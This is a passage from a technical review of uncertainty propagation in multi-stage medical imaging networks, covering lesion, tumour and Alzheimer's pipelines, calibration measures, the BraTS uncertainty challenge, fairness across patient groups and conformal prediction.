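The gain from samples is also harder to attribute to uncertainty, because sampling differs from the ordinary cascade in two other ways. Averaging the downstream answers can improve accuracy by itself, and training on randomly chosen samples exposes the network to more varied inputs.

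### Could chance explain the lesion gains?

The lesion experiment has the most data but the weakest statistics. Mehta and colleagues report no significance test for it, because a test would have meant training each version several times, at about four days per run. They kept the data split and the random seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator) the same throughout, and argue that this makes the comparison fair without repeated runs.

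Arbel had recently co-authored *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021), which instead advises researchers to vary the seeds and data splits, because a result from one fixed set of choices may not hold for another. The team measured how much results change with arbitrary choices in five machine-learning tasks, including image segmentation. The choice of data caused the most variance, generally more than twice as much as the starting weights.

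Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated comparisons that run each method once and count one as better only if its gain is at least as large as those typically published. These comparisons produced a false winner about 10 per cent of the time and missed about 75 per cent of real, meaningful improvements. None of the five tasks involved 3D medical scans, so the exact rates may not apply to the lesion experiment, but they suggest that a single run can easily mislead in either direction.

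Fixed seeds may not give the lesion networks the same starting weights. A network with an extra input channel has more weights in its first layer, so initializing it uses more random numbers, and the same seed would normally produce different starting weights in later layers too.

The entropy results give a rough idea of how much this might matter. Although the entropy map is redundant, it raised the lesion score by 0.0014 with MC dropout, 0.0037 with the dropout ensemble and 0.0094 with the deep ensemble. The papers do not discuss these gains, which must come from easier training or chance.

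Entropy could plausibly make training easier because it magnifies differences between low probabilities. A lesion probability of 0.01 is 1 per cent of the maximum probability, but its entropy of 0.056 is 8 per cent of the maximum entropy. Areas with a low lesion probability therefore stand out more on an entropy map, which could help the network find small lesions.

The gains could also be noise between runs. If chance alone can move the score by 0.0094, it could account for about half of the main gain of 0.0178. The Alzheimer's results are compatible with noise because entropy alone slightly reduced the ADAS-13 error with every sampling method, but never significantly.

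It is also unclear why mutual information scored only 0.8419 with MC dropout, even though it overlaps with variance. That score is 0.022 below variance and slightly below the scans-only baseline. Noise could contribute, but variance also beat mutual information with both ensembles and in the Alzheimer's pipeline, so the form of the map probably matters. Nair and colleagues found that mutual information and entropy highlight lesion edges more strongly than variance does. This extra emphasis on edges may be of little use to a network that already has the mean output.

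The variance map raised the lesion score with all three sampling methods, by 0.0178, 0.0132 and 0.0126, which is the best evidence that the improvement is not due to chance. The three results are not independent, because the two kinds of ensemble use the same five upstream networks and all versions use the same data split. But the gains are consistent and larger than those from entropy, so the variance map probably helps, though the exact benefit is uncertain. The smaller differences between variants, such as the 0.0057 between variance and all three measures with the deep ensemble, are not enough to rank them.

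The tumour results have a similar gap despite their significance tests. The t-test compares two trained networks across 66 patients, so it accounts for differences between patients but not for chance variation between training runs. Adding the variance map improved results in all 18 tumour comparisons (two synthetic scans, three regions and three sampling methods), and 12 of the gains were significant, so chance differences between patients are unlikely to explain the improvement. Only the Alzheimer's experiment included repeated training runs of each version.

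The group could feasibly have run a limited check of the lesion result. Training the ordinary cascade and the version with the variance map four more times each would have taken about 32 days on one machine, at four days per run. The group could also have resampled the test patients, without retraining, to see how much the gain depends on which patients were in the test set.

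## Whether the uncertainty is reliable and reaches the final result

In all three pipelines, Arbel's group used upstream uncertainty to make the downstream answer more accurate. The group left to future work the question of whether the confidence estimates for the final answers also improved. Higher accuracy does not guarantee better confidence estimates, because a network can make fewer mistakes and still assign just as much confidence to the ones it makes.

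The group's scores can't show whether the uncertainty is reliable either. The area under the lesion detection curve depends only on how the network ranks voxels, because the curve covers every cut-off. Halving every lesion probability would leave the area unchanged, even though a voxel at 0.9 would drop to 0.45. The Dice score depends only on which side of the cut-off each voxel falls on. In the Alzheimer's pipeline, a predicted ADAS-13 score of 25 is evaluated the same way whether the true score is probably within 2 points of it or within 15.

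A direct test would need downstream networks that estimate their own uncertainty, for example with dropout. Researchers could then compare those estimates with the actual errors, with and without the upstream uncertainty map. They could also corrupt the upstream output and check whether the final uncertainty rises.

### What counts as reliable

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the candidate lesions to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80 per cent should be real. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

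$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, $\text{acc}_b$ is the fraction of predictions in the bin that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. If a network gives each of 100 candidates a probability of 0.9 and only 70 are real, the bin's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.2.

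*A 3D Probabilistic Deep Learning System for Detection and Diagnosis* (Ozdemir, Russell and Berlin, 2019) compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies for software that detects lung nodules (small growths) on CT scans. With dropout off, as it normally is when making predictions, the detection network was overconfident. Averaging over dropout samples brought its probabilities close to the observed frequencies.

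Calibration error is less useful for judging a tumour map. About 99.9 per cent of the voxels in a brain tumour scan are healthy, so an average over all voxels mostly reflects background that is easy to classify. Mehta, Filos and colleagues (2021) add in *QU-BraTS* that a simple rescaling of the probabilities can give an ordinary network the same calibration error as one that draws samples, so the measure can't be used to distinguish them.

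Strict calibration also matters less to another network than to a doctor. A variance of 0.16 isn't a probability of error. If the upstream network always understates its uncertainty by half, the downstream network can learn to correct for that. But it can't correct for a change in the relationship between uncertainty and error after training, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. So the uncertainty map needs to be higher where the errors are, and a given value needs to mean the same thing for new patients as it did in training.

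### Scoring the maps in a tumour challenge

Arbel's group helped run a contest on the quality of uncertainty maps as part of the BraTS challenge in 2019 and 2020. Each team submitted a tumour segmentation and an uncertainty from 0 to 100 for every voxel. The organisers discarded the voxels at or above an uncertainty cut-off, calculated the Dice score on the rest, and repeated this at lower cut-offs. If the uncertain voxels are mostly mistakes, the Dice score rises as the cut-off falls.

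A team could also raise its Dice score by discarding nearly everything, which would leave a clinician to check it all. The organisers therefore tracked how many correct voxels each team threw away, separately for tumour and healthy tissue. For tumour, the discarded share at cut-off $\tau$ is

$$\text{FTP}_\tau = \frac{TP_{100} - TP_\tau}{TP_{100}}$$

where $TP_\tau$ is the number of correct tumour voxels that remain. FTN is the same share for healthy voxels. The final score combines the areas $A$ under the three curves, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

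$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{Dice}} + (1 - A_{\text{FTP}}) + (1 - A_{\text{FTN}})}{3}$$

Mehta and colleagues give two example images. Lowering the cut-off to 25 raises the Dice score from 0.94 to 0.97 in one and from 0.92 to 0.975 in the other. In the image with the larger gain, the lower cut-off also discards more of the correct tumour voxels, 25 per cent compared with 10 per cent.

Fourteen teams took part in 2020, and their methods were tested on 166 patients. Three teams that tied for 13th place in segmentation came second, fifth and sixth for uncertainty, so someone building a pipeline can't assume that the most accurate upstream network also gives the best uncertainty map.

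The winner, Team SCAN from Bern, trained its network to predict the probability that each voxel's predicted label was wrong. The team then found that it scored higher by marking every tumour prediction as certain and keeping uncertainty only for voxels labelled healthy.

A made-up example shows why this raises the score. Suppose a network marks 1,000 voxels as tumour, of which 900 are correct, and misses another 100. One map flags all 200 mistakes, along with a fifth of the correct tumour voxels. Its Dice score rises to 1, but flagging the correct voxels incurs a penalty of 0.2, so its score at that cut-off is (1 + 0.8 + 1)/3, or 0.93. Another map flags only the 100 missed voxels. Its Dice score is 0.95, but it incurs no penalty, so it scores higher overall, at 0.98, even though it flags none of the 100 voxels wrongly marked as tumour.

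Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. In one patient, SCAN's map never marked false tumour inside the ventricles as uncertain, so a later step that relied on the map would have had no sign of the error. The uncertainty map in the group's synthetic FLAIR example helped to correct the same kind of mistake. As a possible fix, they suggest tracking false tumour and missed tumour separately as the cut-off falls. Until that is done, a map that scores well under rules written for clinical review may still be a poor input for another network.

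### Patient groups can differ

The same uncertainty value can also mean different things for different patients. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) discarded uncertain predictions and measured the performance gap between two groups on the remaining ones. If a network makes more mistakes in one group, its uncertainty should also be higher there, so discarding uncertain predictions should shrink the gap.

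They compared ordinary training with two methods meant to even out performance between groups. One balances the training data so that both groups contribute equally. The other, GroupDRO, reweights the groups during training to improve results for the group with worse performance.

For skin lesions, they compared patients under 60 with older ones. Balancing reduced the initial accuracy gap but lowered accuracy in both groups, and the gap grew as they discarded uncertain predictions. The ordinary network's gap started larger but shrank as they discarded them. For brain tumours, they compared large tumours with small ones. Balancing again made the whole-tumour gap grow as uncertain predictions were discarded, and Dice scores for the tumour core and enhancing tumour fell in both groups.

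The Alzheimer's task used ADNI scans, as the group's pipeline did. Under balancing, the gap between people under 70 and older people grew with filtering on both cognitive tests. GroupDRO gave the lowest errors, and its gap shrank with filtering, so evening out performance doesn't always damage the uncertainty estimates.

Balancing also left less training data, which may explain part of the damage. The balanced tumour network was trained on 60 patients instead of 198, and the balanced Alzheimer's network on 326 instead of 603. A fairer comparison would have cut the ordinary training set to the same size.

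The downstream network in a pipeline may learn a single rule for using uncertainty and apply it to all patients. If low variance indicates a reliable prediction in large tumours but not in small ones, a network trained mostly on large tumours will rely too heavily on the uncertainty map when the tumour is small. The pipeline experiments included separate scores for small, medium and large lesions, but no other results by patient group.

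### An earlier pipeline that measured final confidence

The lung nodule paper that preceded the group's work, *Propagating Uncertainty in Multi-Stage Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ozdemir, Woodward and Berlin, 2017), did examine confidence in the final answer. Its first network segmented each slice of a CT scan 50 times with dropout. A second network took the mean and standard deviation of those outputs, along with the original image, as three input channels and decided whether each candidate was a nodule, again with 50 dropout runs.

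They scored the final probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a nodule and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a confident mistake costs the most. The researchers weighted the score because real nodules were rare among the candidates.

| Final network | Brier score |
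|---|---|
| Ordinary network, image only | 0.1045 |
| Dropout network, image only | 0.1214 |
| Dropout network with segmentation mean and uncertainty | 0.1010 |
| Average of the two dropout networks | 0.0948 |

The extra channels improved the dropout network's score and lowered its average uncertainty. But Ozdemir and colleagues did not test a version that received the mean without the uncertainty, so the mean could account for all of the gain. Arbel's group later ran that comparison but did not measure final confidence. So neither study shows that an uncertainty map makes the final confidence more reliable.

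Mehta claims in the thesis to have developed the first such framework in medical imaging. The 2017 system also limits that claim, because it passed on a mean and a measure of spread as extra channels two years before the group's workshop paper. The group objected that the 2017 system's two stages are too similar, but the same objection applies to the multiple sclerosis pipeline, where both steps detect the same lesions. The tumour and Alzheimer's pipelines have a stronger claim to being new, because they pass uncertainty between different kinds of task.

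A system's final confidence can fail even when it looks well calibrated, as in the 2019 lung system, which used dropout and five networks to estimate each patient's probability of cancer. Ozdemir and colleagues set aside the patients with the most uncertain predictions, as if referring them to a radiologist. They scored the rest by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a patient with cancer gets a higher probability than one without. As they set aside more patients, the area rose from 0.87 to at most 0.885, then fell.

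The fall came from patients who had cancer but whose predicted probability of cancer was close to zero. The detection step had not found a visibly malignant nodule in them, so the diagnosis network received only harmless-looking candidates and confidently predicted no cancer. Ozdemir and colleagues call this an "unavoidable weakness" of systems that rely on other imperfect systems. Arbel's group partly avoids this weakness because its downstream networks also receive the whole scan.

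### Carrying uncertainty through to the answer

In *Propagation and Attribution of Uncertainty in Medical Imaging Pipelines*, Feiner, Menten and colleagues (2023) criticise attaching uncertainty maps as input channels. They argue that nobody can then work out how much of the final uncertainty came from the earlier step. They instead send a distribution of images through the pipeline.

Their upstream network reconstructs an MRI image from incomplete scanner data. It outputs a mean brightness and a variance for each pixel, and the software draws $T$ images from that distribution. For each image, the downstream network predicts a value $\hat y_t$, such as brain volume, and a variance $\Delta_t$ for its own uncertainty. The joint variance is

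$$\text{Var}[y] \approx \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t - \bar y)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t$$

where $\bar y$ is the average prediction. The first term measures how much the answer changes from one plausible image to another, and Feiner and colleagues attribute it to the reconstruction. They attribute the other term to the downstream step. For yes-or-no answers they use entropy and mutual information in the same way.

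They tested the method by making the scan faster, which leaves less data for the reconstruction. These are the brain volume results in millilitres, with uncertainties as standard deviations:

| Scan speed-up | From reconstruction | From downstream step | Joint uncertainty | Actual error (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 22.0 | 59.9 | 64.2 | 78.9 |
| 4× | 24.6 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 80.9 |
| 6× | 25.1 | 62.3 | 67.6 | 81.6 |
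| 8× | 24.6 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 83.7 |

The joint uncertainty rises as the scan gets faster, as it should, but it is too low. In a well-calibrated system it would roughly equal the L2 error, a measure like the one in the Alzheimer's experiment. The actual error is 19 to 23 per cent larger than the uncertainty. Feiner and colleagues say that calibration remains unresolved. Their method leaves out model uncertainty, which could explain some of the shortfall.

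The attribution is also hard to interpret. Reconstruction accounts for only 12 to 14 per cent of the joint variance. Between the slowest and fastest scans, about 85 per cent of the increase in variance is attributed to the downstream network, although the experiment was designed to make only the reconstruction harder. The downstream network is less certain when it gets poorer images, so some uncertainty that starts upstream is counted as downstream.

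Drawing each pixel independently probably makes this worse because a volume varies more when pixels change together, as with the edge of the hippocampus. Feiner and colleagues acknowledge ignoring these links between pixels. *Uncertainty Propagation for Echocardiography Clinical Metric Estimation via Contour Sampling* (2025) describes one way to avoid this problem in heart ultrasound, which is to sample whole outlines of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and calculate the clinical measurement from each.

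In a second test, the pipeline classified knees as left or right. As the speed-up rose from 4 to 64 times, accuracy fell from 99.2 to 96.7 per cent, and the reconstruction's share of the uncertainty rose from 16 to 25 per cent. The task is so easy that the results are weak evidence about harder diagnoses.

### Turning uncertainty into a calibrated interval

By 2025, researchers could correct final uncertainties that are too small. *CUTE-MRI* tests its system on the volume of knee cartilage and on how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The raw spread of the measurements is poorly calibrated, so the paper adjusts it with conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on other patients.

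For each patient $i$ in a separate calibration set, the software divides the actual error by the predicted standard deviation:

$$s_i = \frac{|w_i - \hat w_i|}{\sigma_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the true measurement and $\hat w_i$ the estimate. It then sorts these ratios. With 99 calibration patients and a target of 90 per cent, it takes the 90th smallest ratio, $\hat q$. The interval for a new patient is $\hat w \pm \hat q\sigma$. If $\hat q$ is 2.5, the raw standard deviation was far too small to use alone, and the software stretches it by that factor.

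The interval will contain the true value for at least 90 per cent of new patients if they resemble the calibration patients. This holds even if the networks are poor, although the intervals will then be wide. CUTE-MRI uses the interval to decide when to stop scanning, for example once the cartilage volume is known to within a chosen precision. However, the basic guarantee applies at a fixed point in the scan, and stopping when the interval looks narrow could favour patients whose estimated uncertainty is too low.

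The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. Intervals could contain the true value for 95 per cent of patients in one group and only 70 per cent in another, and still reach 90 per cent overall if the first group made up four-fifths of patients. The fairness study found the same weakness in uncertainty maps.

*Leveraging Uncertainties in Medical Prediction Systems*, the Tübingen thesis from April 2026, addresses that problem by calibrating separately for subgroups, and applies this to dose estimates in radiation therapy. It also covers passing uncertainty from fast MRI to segmentation, and a system that adjusts scan time in the same way as CUTE-MRI. For glaucoma, the software averages the diagnosis over many plausible segmentations, which significantly improved performance and robustness. The thesis treats calibration and passing uncertainty on as separate tasks, and Arbel's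 group tested only the second.

Arbel's group has also estimated uncertainty in predictions that could more directly guide treatment. In *Improving Image-Based Precision Medicine with Uncertainty-Aware Causal Models*, Durso-Finley, Falet and colleagues (2023) used brain scans to predict how much a treatment would help an individual with multiple sclerosis, and how uncertain that prediction was. If two patients had the same predicted benefit, a doctor could have good reason to recommend a risky drug only to the one whose benefit was more certain. Checking these uncertainties is difficult because each patient receives one treatment, and nobody sees what would have happened with another. The model estimates the uncertainty of a final prediction and, unlike the pipelines, doesn't pass uncertainty between imaging steps.

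### Where the approach stands in 2026

Later results are mixed on whether upstream uncertainty helps. In *Influence of uncertainty estimation techniques on false-positive reduction in liver lesion detection*, Bhat, Pluim and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to remove false detections, using features from the uncertainty maps and the shapes of the detected lesions. The classifier improved detection on both MRI and CT scans, but the uncertainty values contributed little. In one example scan, the map of model uncertainty from MC dropout was almost empty, so a later step could learn little from it, while the ensemble's map outlined the lesions. The classifier also received only summary features for each lesion, which gave it less information than the downstream networks from Arbel's group received.

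In September 2026, *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* reported a similar result for final confidence. The researchers tested a network that segments a brain tumour and predicts its grade and two genetic features on 236 patients. They combined segmentation and classification uncertainty into one trust score, but it did not consistently identify unreliable diagnoses better than classification uncertainty alone. This is evidence that more uncertainty information does not always help, but it is weaker evidence against the group's cascade. The two tasks share one network's internal features, so the classification uncertainty may already reflect problems with the segmentation.

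Computation is less of an obstacle than it was in the group's experiments. *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (2022), a review of 130 papers, distinguishes sampling methods from faster ones that estimate uncertainty in a single run. Feiner's upstream network uses a single-run method, but the pipeline must still run the downstream network on many images. The theory is less developed. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (2025), a particle physics paper, reports that its authors knew of no theoretical analysis of how uncertainty passes through a chain of deep networks.

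There is little evidence for clinical use. The lung, knee, brain and glioma studies all used stored scans, and CUTE-MRI only simulated faster scanning by hiding part of the data from completed scans. The glioma researchers say that systems like theirs still have limited clinical use, partly because neural networks lack reliable confidence scores.
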